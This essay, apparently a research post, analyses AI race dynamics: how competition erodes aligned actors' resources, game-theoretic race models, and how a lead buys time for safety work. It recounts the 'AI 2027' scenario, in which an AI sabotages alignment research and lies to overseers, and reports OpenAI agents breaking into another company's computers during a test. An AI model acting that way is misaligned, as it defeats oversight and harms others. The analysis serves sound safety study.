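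He also thinks a locust-like future might not be entirely worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. Cooperation might also survive where it is useful, though kindness to the weak probably would not. He leaves these questions open, but thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be very bad.

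### A 5% disadvantage over many doublings

How quickly competition erodes good values depends on the size of the disadvantage and the amount of growth. Suppose aligned actors start with a share *s* of all resources and grow at a rate 5% lower than their rivals'. After the rivals have doubled their resources *n* times, the aligned share is

*s × 2^(−0.05n) / (s × 2^(−0.05n) + 1 − s)*

The second column of the table shows how much the ratio of the aligned actors' resources to their rivals' has changed since the start. The other columns show the aligned actors' share of all resources for three starting shares.

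| Doublings by rivals | Resources relative to rivals | Share if they start with 99% | Share if they start with 90% | Share if they start with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 98.6% | 86% | 41% |
| 40 | 25% | 96% | 69% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 76% | 22% | 3% |

After 100 doublings, aligned actors who started with 99% of everything still have about three quarters, while those who started with half are almost irrelevant. The starting share can therefore matter as much as the disadvantage in growth. If nearly all developers align their systems, the few unaligned ones grow faster but still need a very long time to take over. Starting from 1%, they draw level only after about 133 doublings.

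The size of the disadvantage matters just as much. Aligned actors who start with half of all resources and grow at a rate 1% lower still have a third of the total after 100 doublings. A larger slowdown could cut their share from 50% to 3%. If halving the alignment tax halved that slowdown, they would keep 15%.

A hundred doublings is more growth than the solar system could support. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and about 44 doublings would bring that to the entire output of the sun. Another 37 would require more than a hundred billion suns, about as many stars as a large galaxy contains. Competition within the solar system might therefore reduce the ratio of aligned actors' resources to their rivals' to a quarter of its original value, but not to 3%.

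These 44 doublings would take more than 1,300 years if the economy kept doubling every 30 years, and less than four years if it doubled every month. In the slower economy, people would have centuries to notice the erosion and respond.

Growth also can't stay exponential once actors have to travel between stars to find new resources, because the volume of space they can reach grows only with the cube of the distance travelled. If aligned settlers travel 5% more slowly than their rivals and nobody gets in their way, they reach 86% of the volume their rivals do. But if both sides start from neighbouring stars, the faster one can surround the slower one and take everything beyond it.

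The calculation assumes that the disadvantage never changes and that nobody takes resources from anybody else. If aligned actors start with half and the disadvantage disappears after ten doublings, their share stops shrinking at 41%. But if larger actors get better technology or cheaper capital, then as their share shrinks, aligned actors grow even more slowly and lose share faster.

### Reinvesting now and spending later

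Aligned actors don't necessarily grow more slowly. If their disadvantage comes from spending on good causes, they can postpone that spending and reinvest everything until the competition ends. Assadi traces this reply to Shulman (2012) and Christiano (2013).

Waiting to give can leave an actor with much more to give, though it doesn't help people who need the money earlier. If charitable spending slows an actor's growth by 5%, it will have a quarter of its rivals' resources by the time theirs have doubled 40 times. If it waits, it keeps up with them and has nearly four times as much to give, even counting what it would have given along the way.

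Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they waited to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within their reach.

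The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a great deal of technical information, along with engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the probes would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year and, at nearly the speed of light, arrive less than four days late. Collisions and differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

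The race is finite, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually become overwhelming. Burning resources for extra speed becomes less worthwhile as unclaimed space runs out, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Mutation is less of a threat than in biology, because computers can compare copies of the instructions and correct errors.

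Hanson agreed in a comment that settlers who control much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned space this way. He added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

Christiano generalized the point in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argued that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist attack as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, so natural selection doesn't favor selfishness as such. It does favor patience, because patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the distant future work harder to shape it.

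This doesn't match most of history, and Christiano explained why. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them drives that lead directly to spreading. Charities and companies can plan, but they have to hire new people, whose values gradually replace those of the founders. An organisation that grows only to serve some other purpose may lose that purpose as it grows. AI systems that can plan ahead and copy their goals exactly might avoid both problems.

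But a patient paperclip maximizer would do just as well as a patient altruist. Christiano was optimistic because he thought people's preferences about the distant future were already mostly altruistic. On this view, competition would remove their short-term selfishness and leave their altruism. He admitted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, before AI systems could fix them in place.

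A commenter doubted that an AI built to keep its values stable would be efficient enough to survive against designs without that restriction. This is the alignment tax again. An actor can put off building hospitals until the competition is over, but if its aligned AI needs 10% more computing power for every task, it needs that power during the competition. So although reinvestment is a strong reply to the worry that altruists give too much away, it is a weak reply to the worry that their systems are less productive.

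### What aligned actors can't postpone

Defence is one use of resources that aligned actors can't postpone. If they own 99% of all resources and the other 1% goes entirely into weapons, they can match those weapons with about 1% of what they have. If they own 76% and the other 24% goes into weapons, they need almost a third. An actor with only 1/32 of its rivals' resources could survive only if defence took at most 1/32 of the resources that attack does. Slower growth can therefore leave an actor militarily vulnerable long before its resources run out.

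Altruists also have to start spending on good causes at some point, which is safe only if rivals can't take what remains. Assadi mentions hunter-gatherers on remote islands, who kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe might isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Until then, altruists who stop competing might lose everything they have saved.

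Patience also fails if others take resources permanently in the meantime. Christiano's claim that we would lose little from a few decades of delay is plausible only if no rival is ready to set out for the same stars. If the first settlers of a star system can hold it forever, a society that spends ten years thinking about its values before launching probes may find the nearest systems occupied. A comment on Carlsmith's talk raised this as a separate failure of strategy-stealing, because a race to launch penalizes people who want to reflect first.

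If territory is easy to defend, that helps aligned actors keep a large share they already hold, but it also helps a faster rival keep whatever it has claimed. A fast takeoff makes this more dangerous if it makes spaceflight possible before people have agreed how to divide up space.

Finally, using some strategies would itself conflict with good values. If the fastest way to grow relies on AI workers that suffer, an aligned actor can't use it now and do good later, because the suffering would already have happened. The same is true of lying, stealing and tyranny. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might even choose cruel methods so that aligned actors couldn't copy them. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

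Nobody knows whether cruelty would be the most competitive strategy. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well economically for about a century, but he considers that a small sample of the possible political systems. If honest and humane arrangements remain more productive, a value-aligned actor gives up little by refusing to harm others. If they don't, it has to accept slower growth or stop its rivals from using harmful methods.

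### Limiting the competition

Christiano pointed out that a majority may be able to stop a harmful minority instead of having to copy it. The majority could also keep its share by taxing faster-growing rivals. With a 5% difference in growth rates, a tax of about 3.4% of the rivals' resources each time those resources doubled would be enough. But the majority would need a way to measure the resources and to collect the tax from powerful AI systems that might fight instead of paying.

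Taxes wouldn't make locust-like agents harmless, so Carlsmith considers stricter measures, such as forbidding anyone to create them or limiting military build-ups and expansion into space. These measures also frighten him, and he compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere might become tyrannical, or might prevent people from experimenting and learning. He still concludes that the best futures probably require limiting competition a good deal, at least from agents with locust-like values.

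Assadi identifies three developments that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence. If each has a 50% chance of happening when the earlier ones fail, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them happens. Anyone confident that humanity will choose its own future must therefore be confident that at least one of them will happen.

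The comment on Carlsmith's talk estimated that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and that leaving locust-like agents unrestrained would lose around 20% of the future's value on average. The 20% figure assumes that good values lose nothing when defence has the advantage. If locust-like agents also reached and kept more territory because they left earlier, the loss would be larger.

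Restraint is easiest while aligned actors still hold most of the resources. With the 5% disadvantage, aligned actors who start with 90% lose their majority after their rivals have doubled about 63 times. That takes about 1,900 years if the rivals double every 30 years, but just over five years if they double every month.

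## How racing changes the care that projects take

We have assumed so far that the careful company works 5% more slowly than its rival, whatever the rival does. A real company might drop some of its precautions when a competitor gets close, or it might keep them because the competitor slows down too. If competition makes it drop half of its precautions, its handicap halves, but its systems also become less likely to end up with good values. It could then win the race with systems that aren't much better aligned than its rival's.

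### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later work on AI races often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as how quickly it could develop the AI if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

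A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

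Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower would then succeed with a probability of about *s − Δ*. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. So it accepts second place if

*(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ*, which means *s ≤ Δ/e*

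The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

If the two teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and enmity is 1, the lead is 0.8. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the lead is only 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%, even though both teams are very capable. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero in the first case but only to 80% in the second.

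The *e* in this formula is the follower's enmity, because it comes from the follower's decision whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if the teams differed, the leader's care would depend on how much the follower minded losing. Even a well-intentioned leader would have to take less care to stay ahead of a hostile follower.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

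The full model has *n* teams, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a team gains more by dropping its precautions than it could by being more skilled.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the chance of disaster in three situations. When no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance is *1 − µ/(en)*. When each team knows only its own, it is *1 − nµ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1))*. When every team knows every capability, it is *1 − µ/(e(n + 1))*. Other formulas apply once *µ* is large enough that the most capable teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

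| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, because it narrows the gap between the best two. The average gap is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. If *µ* is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

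Ignorance is safest because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a team that sees a close rival can also take more risks. But each team in this model chooses its safety level once and can't adjust it after seeing what the others do. Whether knowledge is dangerous depends heavily on this assumption.

### How unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (2019) instead treats the race as a series of rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs something and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where the speed *s* is greater than 1. Developers earn small profits along the way, and the first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize. If the winner never took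 precautions, it loses everything with probability *p*.

In the evolutionary version, many developers play against each other, and those who earn less tend to copy those who earn more. Suppose the prize is worth far more than the profits along the way. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize equally. Two unsafe developers also split it equally, and finish *s* times as fast, but keep their shares only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers would therefore be better off if they all played safe than if they all played unsafe, provided *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

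Unsafe play can spread anyway, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one. If each developer meets one safe and one unsafe rival, an unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes in total, while a safe developer wins half a prize. Unsafe play spreads when *3s(1 − p)* is greater than 1, which is the same as *p* being below 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If playing unsafe makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers end up playing unsafe, against their collective interest, whenever the risk is between 33% and 78%. If safe development is only 5% slower, the range is 5% to 68%. The upper limit never falls below two thirds, however little precautions slow development. In this game even a tiny speed advantage wins the whole prize, so a careful project can't protect itself just by keeping its alignment tax small.

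The result changes when the prize is far away and developers depend on their profits. In one of Cimpeanu and colleagues' settings, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, but half the time customers find out and refuse to buy. Safe developers then earn more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, whatever the risk of disaster. If that risk is below 33%, developers may take more care than serves their own interests, since they would all earn more without precautions. These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, not the harm a disaster would do to others.

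Unsafe play also becomes less common when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of neighbours, makes almost no difference. These simulations had 100 to about 1,000 developers, so they may be a poor guide to a takeoff led by a handful of companies.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online for money. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. Safe development moved a company forward one step per round, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

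The company in front at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe more often than those in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

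The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a participant had just played safe, their odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would turn an even chance into 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had played safe, each further step behind multiplied the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.3, which would turn an even chance into 57%.

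The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first moves. After a participant had played unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Setbacks also harmed only the company that caused them, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would harm everybody.

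### When rivals can respond to each other

The participants tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. That habit can also slow a race, if each project expects that speeding up will make the other speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when this expectation is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

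In the simplest case, the disaster has a constant chance *λ* of striking per unit of time while the leading firm is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, the firms can't sustain lasting restraint, so they race.
- If *λ* is between that and *(1 − g)α*, they may either race or stay level with the threshold.
- If *λ* is above *(1 − g)α*, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is.

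The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of both holding back. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as capability can, the cutoffs are about 0.4% and 0.8% a month. This assumes that the firms discount future profits enough for their total value to be finite.

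Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. If the rival will instead hold back once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. An aligned project could therefore make the race safer by convincing its rival that it will hold back if the rival does.

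Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar argument about countries. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States not to provoke it into one. If the danger lies between the two cutoffs, believing in a race could be enough to cause one. If the danger lies below both, reassuring China would not prevent a race between countries that care only about their own gains.

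Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed lag, until they deploy it. The longer the lag, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. If the risk is high enough, restraint survives at any lag, but if the risk is between the cutoffs, restraint may survive only when the lag is short.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance is safest, but the two models differ in how projects can use what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses its precautions only once, so it can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. In the other model, a firm keeps watching its rival, so it can also catch and punish cheating. Knowledge is therefore more likely to help if takeoff leaves enough time to respond, and more likely to do harm if each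 project has to make one final decision about safety.

### One careful laboratory among several

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three laboratories. Takeoff begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

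Safety research continues throughout, so a slower takeoff leaves more time to learn how to control each new system. A laboratory slows down by another month only if this reduces the danger enough. Gan measures the reduction in *cumulative hazard*, the sum of monthly risk over the whole takeoff. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. The ordinary disadvantage of waiting accounts for 0.25 points, 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership.

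If all three laboratories had to follow the same rule, chosen to maximise their combined value, they would demand only 0.25 points. They would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. The contest explains most of the difference partly because Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then made the contest in his model strong enough to produce that result.

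If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the careful laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. If it cuts its research share only to 10%, its chance of winning is about one in five, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to 68%.

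In Gan's model, a much smaller handicap has little effect. A laboratory that is 5% slower than the other two finishes about a month late, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 32%. In the SAFE/UNSAFE game, a laboratory with the same handicap loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival. The results differ because Gan assumes that customers can switch to a later product, while the game gives everything to whoever finishes first. The game's assumption would be closer to the truth if the winner of takeoff could overpower everyone else.

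Gan also finds that two laboratories would race less than three. The two would take about 28 months and face a 53% risk, while four or five would put as much computing power into research as the model allows and face an 81% risk. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, each developer in that paper's model decides only once, so the model cannot represent retaliation or gradual restraint.

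Precautions can also make a race faster. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, each would respond to the lower danger by putting the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk would still fall, but only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety spending under the common rule.

Publishing every discovery immediately would work much better in this model, because no laboratory could get ahead and so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. All would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Spillovers could therefore help the aligned project both by keeping it close to its rivals and by giving them less reason to race. But even a short delay before publication would restore some of the reward for being first.

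### When a shorter takeoff weakens care

In all of these models, the effect of a fast takeoff on safety depends on whether the precautions, the danger and the projects' reactions speed up along with everything else, so speed alone does not make a takeoff dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include calendar time, but it is easy to add. Suppose full precautions take three months, and differences in skill spread the teams' finishing dates over six months of a 24-month takeoff. The largest possible lead is then twice as long as the precautions take, so *µ* is 2. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability, the chance of disaster is 42%. Now suppose takeoff lasts two months and the spread in finishing dates shrinks in proportion, to two weeks. If the precautions still take three months, *µ* falls to 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 94%.

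If the delay from precautions also shrinks in proportion, as it does when precautions slow every step by 5%, *µ* stays at 2 and the risk stays at 42%. So a fixed delay is the kind of precaution that projects are most likely to abandon in a fast takeoff, and the kind that puts a project furthest behind if the project keeps it.

In the SAFE/UNSAFE game, a short race makes the final prize more important than the profits along the way. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a profit of 4 per round, shared between the two developers. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and unsafe play spreads across a wide range of risk levels. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. A takeoff with few product generations before the decisive one would therefore weaken care more than one with many, since customers would have less time to punish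 bad products.

Suppose capability and profits grow ten times as fast as in the earlier example of Fudenberg and Koh's two firms. If safety research also speeds up tenfold, the cutoffs rise from about 0.4% and 0.8% a month to 4% and 8%. If safety research stays at its old speed, they rise to 8% and 16%. A danger of 1% a month would restrain the firms in the slower takeoff but not in either faster one. If the monthly danger also rose tenfold and safety research sped up to match, the speed of takeoff would make no difference.

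The time it takes to notice cheating would still matter. If every rate in the model rose tenfold, the longest delay at which two firms would still show restraint would be a tenth as long. A limit of five months in a slow takeoff would become about two weeks in one ten times faster.

Gan tested takeoffs of different lengths. The first column of the table shows how long takeoff would last if each laboratory used half of its computing power for capability research. The other columns show how much computing power the laboratories actually use for it when they race, and the resulting chance of catastrophe.

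| Length of takeoff at 50% research | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% |

Laboratories race harder in the shorter takeoffs because Gan assumes that every takeoff in the first column carries the same 75% risk. A shorter takeoff concentrates that risk in fewer months, so each month with a dangerous system carries more risk and laboratories have more reason to hurry. This reason would disappear if all the danger came from creating new systems rather than using them.

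The calculation also assumes that a month's head start is equally valuable in every takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a month probably produces a larger capability lead, which would strengthen the temptation to race. When Gan doubled the value of a head start in the 18-month case, the laboratories' research share rose from 50% to 95%.

### When shared danger restrains everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, even though a disaster that would ruin every project seems to give all of them a reason to be careful. The main results of *To regulate or not* also stay the same when the developers share the risk.

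If holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a project's decision. Suppose that deploying a certain AI system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever deploys it, and that somebody certainly will. A project that holds back faces the same 30% chance and also gives up the prize, however large the catastrophe would be. If holding back would reduce the chance to 10%, the benefit of restraint would grow with the size of the catastrophe, and the prospect of a large enough one would deter the project from deploying.

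In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so the leader can reduce it alone. This is why a high enough risk makes restraint possible even between selfish firms. When two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger alone, because the other may carry on. American companies are currently a few weeks apart, which is closer to being level, so restraint would probably have to begin with several companies at once.

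Shared danger also restrains a project only if it would prefer its rival's success to a disaster. A project aligned with humanity may not, if it believes that a careless rival's success would leave the future with nothing of value. Its enmity is then close to 1, even if it has no ill will towards anyone. Suppose such a project is behind by 0.1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Its determination not to lose forces the leader to lower its safety level to 0.1. If the project minded the rival's success only a tenth as much and the leader knew this, the leader could maintain full safety.

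## What a lead can buy for safety

Precautions can make an aligned project lose the race if it is behind or level with its rivals, but a project that is ahead can use its lead to take them. With a three-month lead, it can stop for up to three months to test its systems and fix the problems it finds without falling behind. It can also keep working at a slower pace. At 75% of its rivals' speed, it loses about a week of its lead each month, so a three-month lead lasts a year.

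Time late in the process is probably worth more than time early, because researchers can't experiment on very powerful systems until they exist. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, relies on this point. One commenter on the essay guessed that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months beforehand.

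How a project gets its lead also matters. Suppose every developer would reach dangerous AI in 12 months. If a careful project speeds up and gets there in nine, it can wait three months, but the others still build dangerous AI at month 12. The careful project can only make better use of those 12 months, and it loses even that benefit if its progress makes the others hurry. If the others instead slow down and need 15 months, the careful project has the same three-month lead, but it can wait until month 15, so dangerous AI arrives three months later.

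### The lead that is left when it matters

How much time a project has for extra safety work depends on its *ultimate lead*, the lead it still has when it reaches the systems that need that work. Outsiders can try to measure its *current lead*, but shared discoveries can make the ultimate lead much shorter. In the earlier example of a leader that makes only 10% of its progress by itself, a three-month lead shrinks to 11 days once research is ten times as fast.

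The lead can also end up longer than it is now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training tasks similar to the American ones more cheaply. If American companies stopped releasing models during takeoff, their lead might grow part of the way to 13 or 14 months.

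Computing power could also lengthen the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, chips turn more directly into researchers and experiments. In a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast. By that rule, a ninefold advantage would make it nearly three times as fast. The United States could give eight ninths of its computing power to safety and still match China's pace in capability research.

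That calculation treats each country as a single project. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies don't. If three American companies each had a third of the American total, each would have three times as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project, but would do research only about 1.7 times as fast.

### Three months of lead and two kinds of safety work

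Suppose an aligned project is 90 days ahead and its next system needs safety work that would take 60 days at today's pace. Some safety work, such as watching how a system behaves over weeks of real use, takes the same number of days however good AI becomes. Other safety work speeds up along with capability research because AI systems do both.

The table compares the two kinds at today's pace and at ten times that pace. In the second row, discoveries spread well enough to keep the leader the same number of discoveries ahead, so its lead shrinks from 90 days to nine. In the third row, every project makes its own discoveries, and the lead stays at 90 days.

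| Pace of research | Lead | If safety work always takes 60 days | If AI speeds up safety work equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 90 days | 30 days to spare | 30 days to spare |
| Ten times as fast, discoveries spread | 9 days | 51 days short | 3 days to spare |
| Ten times as fast, discoveries stay secret | 90 days | 30 days to spare | 84 days to spare |

When discoveries spread, the speed of takeoff determines whether the project has time for safety work that takes a fixed number of days. The project has a month to spare in a slower takeoff but falls 51 days behind in a fast one, when 51 days bring as much progress as 17 months do today. If AI speeds up the safety work, the project uses two thirds of its lead at either pace. A fast takeoff even helps if the lead stays at 90 days, because the project can do ten times as much research in that time.

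Some safety work speeds up and some doesn't, and even a small part that doesn't can use up the whole lead. In the second row, if 10% of the original 60 days of work has to happen at human pace, that part takes six days and the rest takes just over five. The total is more than 11 days, but the lead is only nine. The project stays in front only if the slow part takes no more than about three days.

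Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research AI could speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they fairly present the other side's argument that more capable systems are better objects to study and can also do the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind hopes to use AI to oversee AI. But people still have to decide whether to believe the automated researchers' results. If those systems may be misaligned, that decision is the part of the research least likely to speed up.

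### The two endings of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He told Lawfare that each step was their best guess at what would happen next. The story has two endings, which differ in whether the leading company uses its lead to slow down and work on safety.

In the scenario AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's newest system makes algorithmic research about 50 times as fast, so two months of research produce roughly eight years of progress at the ordinary pace. OpenBrain's staff then find signs, but no proof, that the system is sabotaging their alignment research.

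In the racing ending, OpenBrain adds some safety training and monitoring and continues at almost full speed. The system designs a successor that shares its goals, and humanity does not survive. In the other ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers separate the system's copies so that they can't agree on a story, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with one whose reasoning they can read. The new system speeds up research only 20-fold, and by December the lead is gone.

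OpenBrain recovers because the government has closed the AI projects of five other American companies and sold the company most of their computers. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, and it then builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners. A committee of 10 to 20 people controls it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, sum up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

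The lead covered only about the first two months of the slowdown, and a fivefold advantage in computing power made the rest possible. The happier ending also assumes that AI does most of the alignment work and that the researchers have an aligned system after about three months. If they had needed two years, the same vote might have lost the race. The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, and the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It does illustrate a practical difficulty with using a lead for safety. The committee has to decide to slow down based on evidence that reasonable people read differently, and every week of argument uses up some of the lead.

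### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable systems if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

That is close to the theory of a lead as a budget, and it shows a weakness in it. The old promise might have let a less careful company take first place. But if two companies are level and both follow the new rule, neither pauses, even if both would like to. The rule also gives a careful company a reason to get further ahead, because it allows itself to stop only when it has done so.

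OpenAI did pause that summer. In July its AI agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until late August. Models had stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks, so even a company with an ordinary lead could pause for two weeks without losing it. The pause also stopped only part of OpenAI's work. In September, OpenAI halted much more of the work on its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would restart only when it was confident of its new safeguards. A company can't know in advance whether its lead will last through a pause like that.

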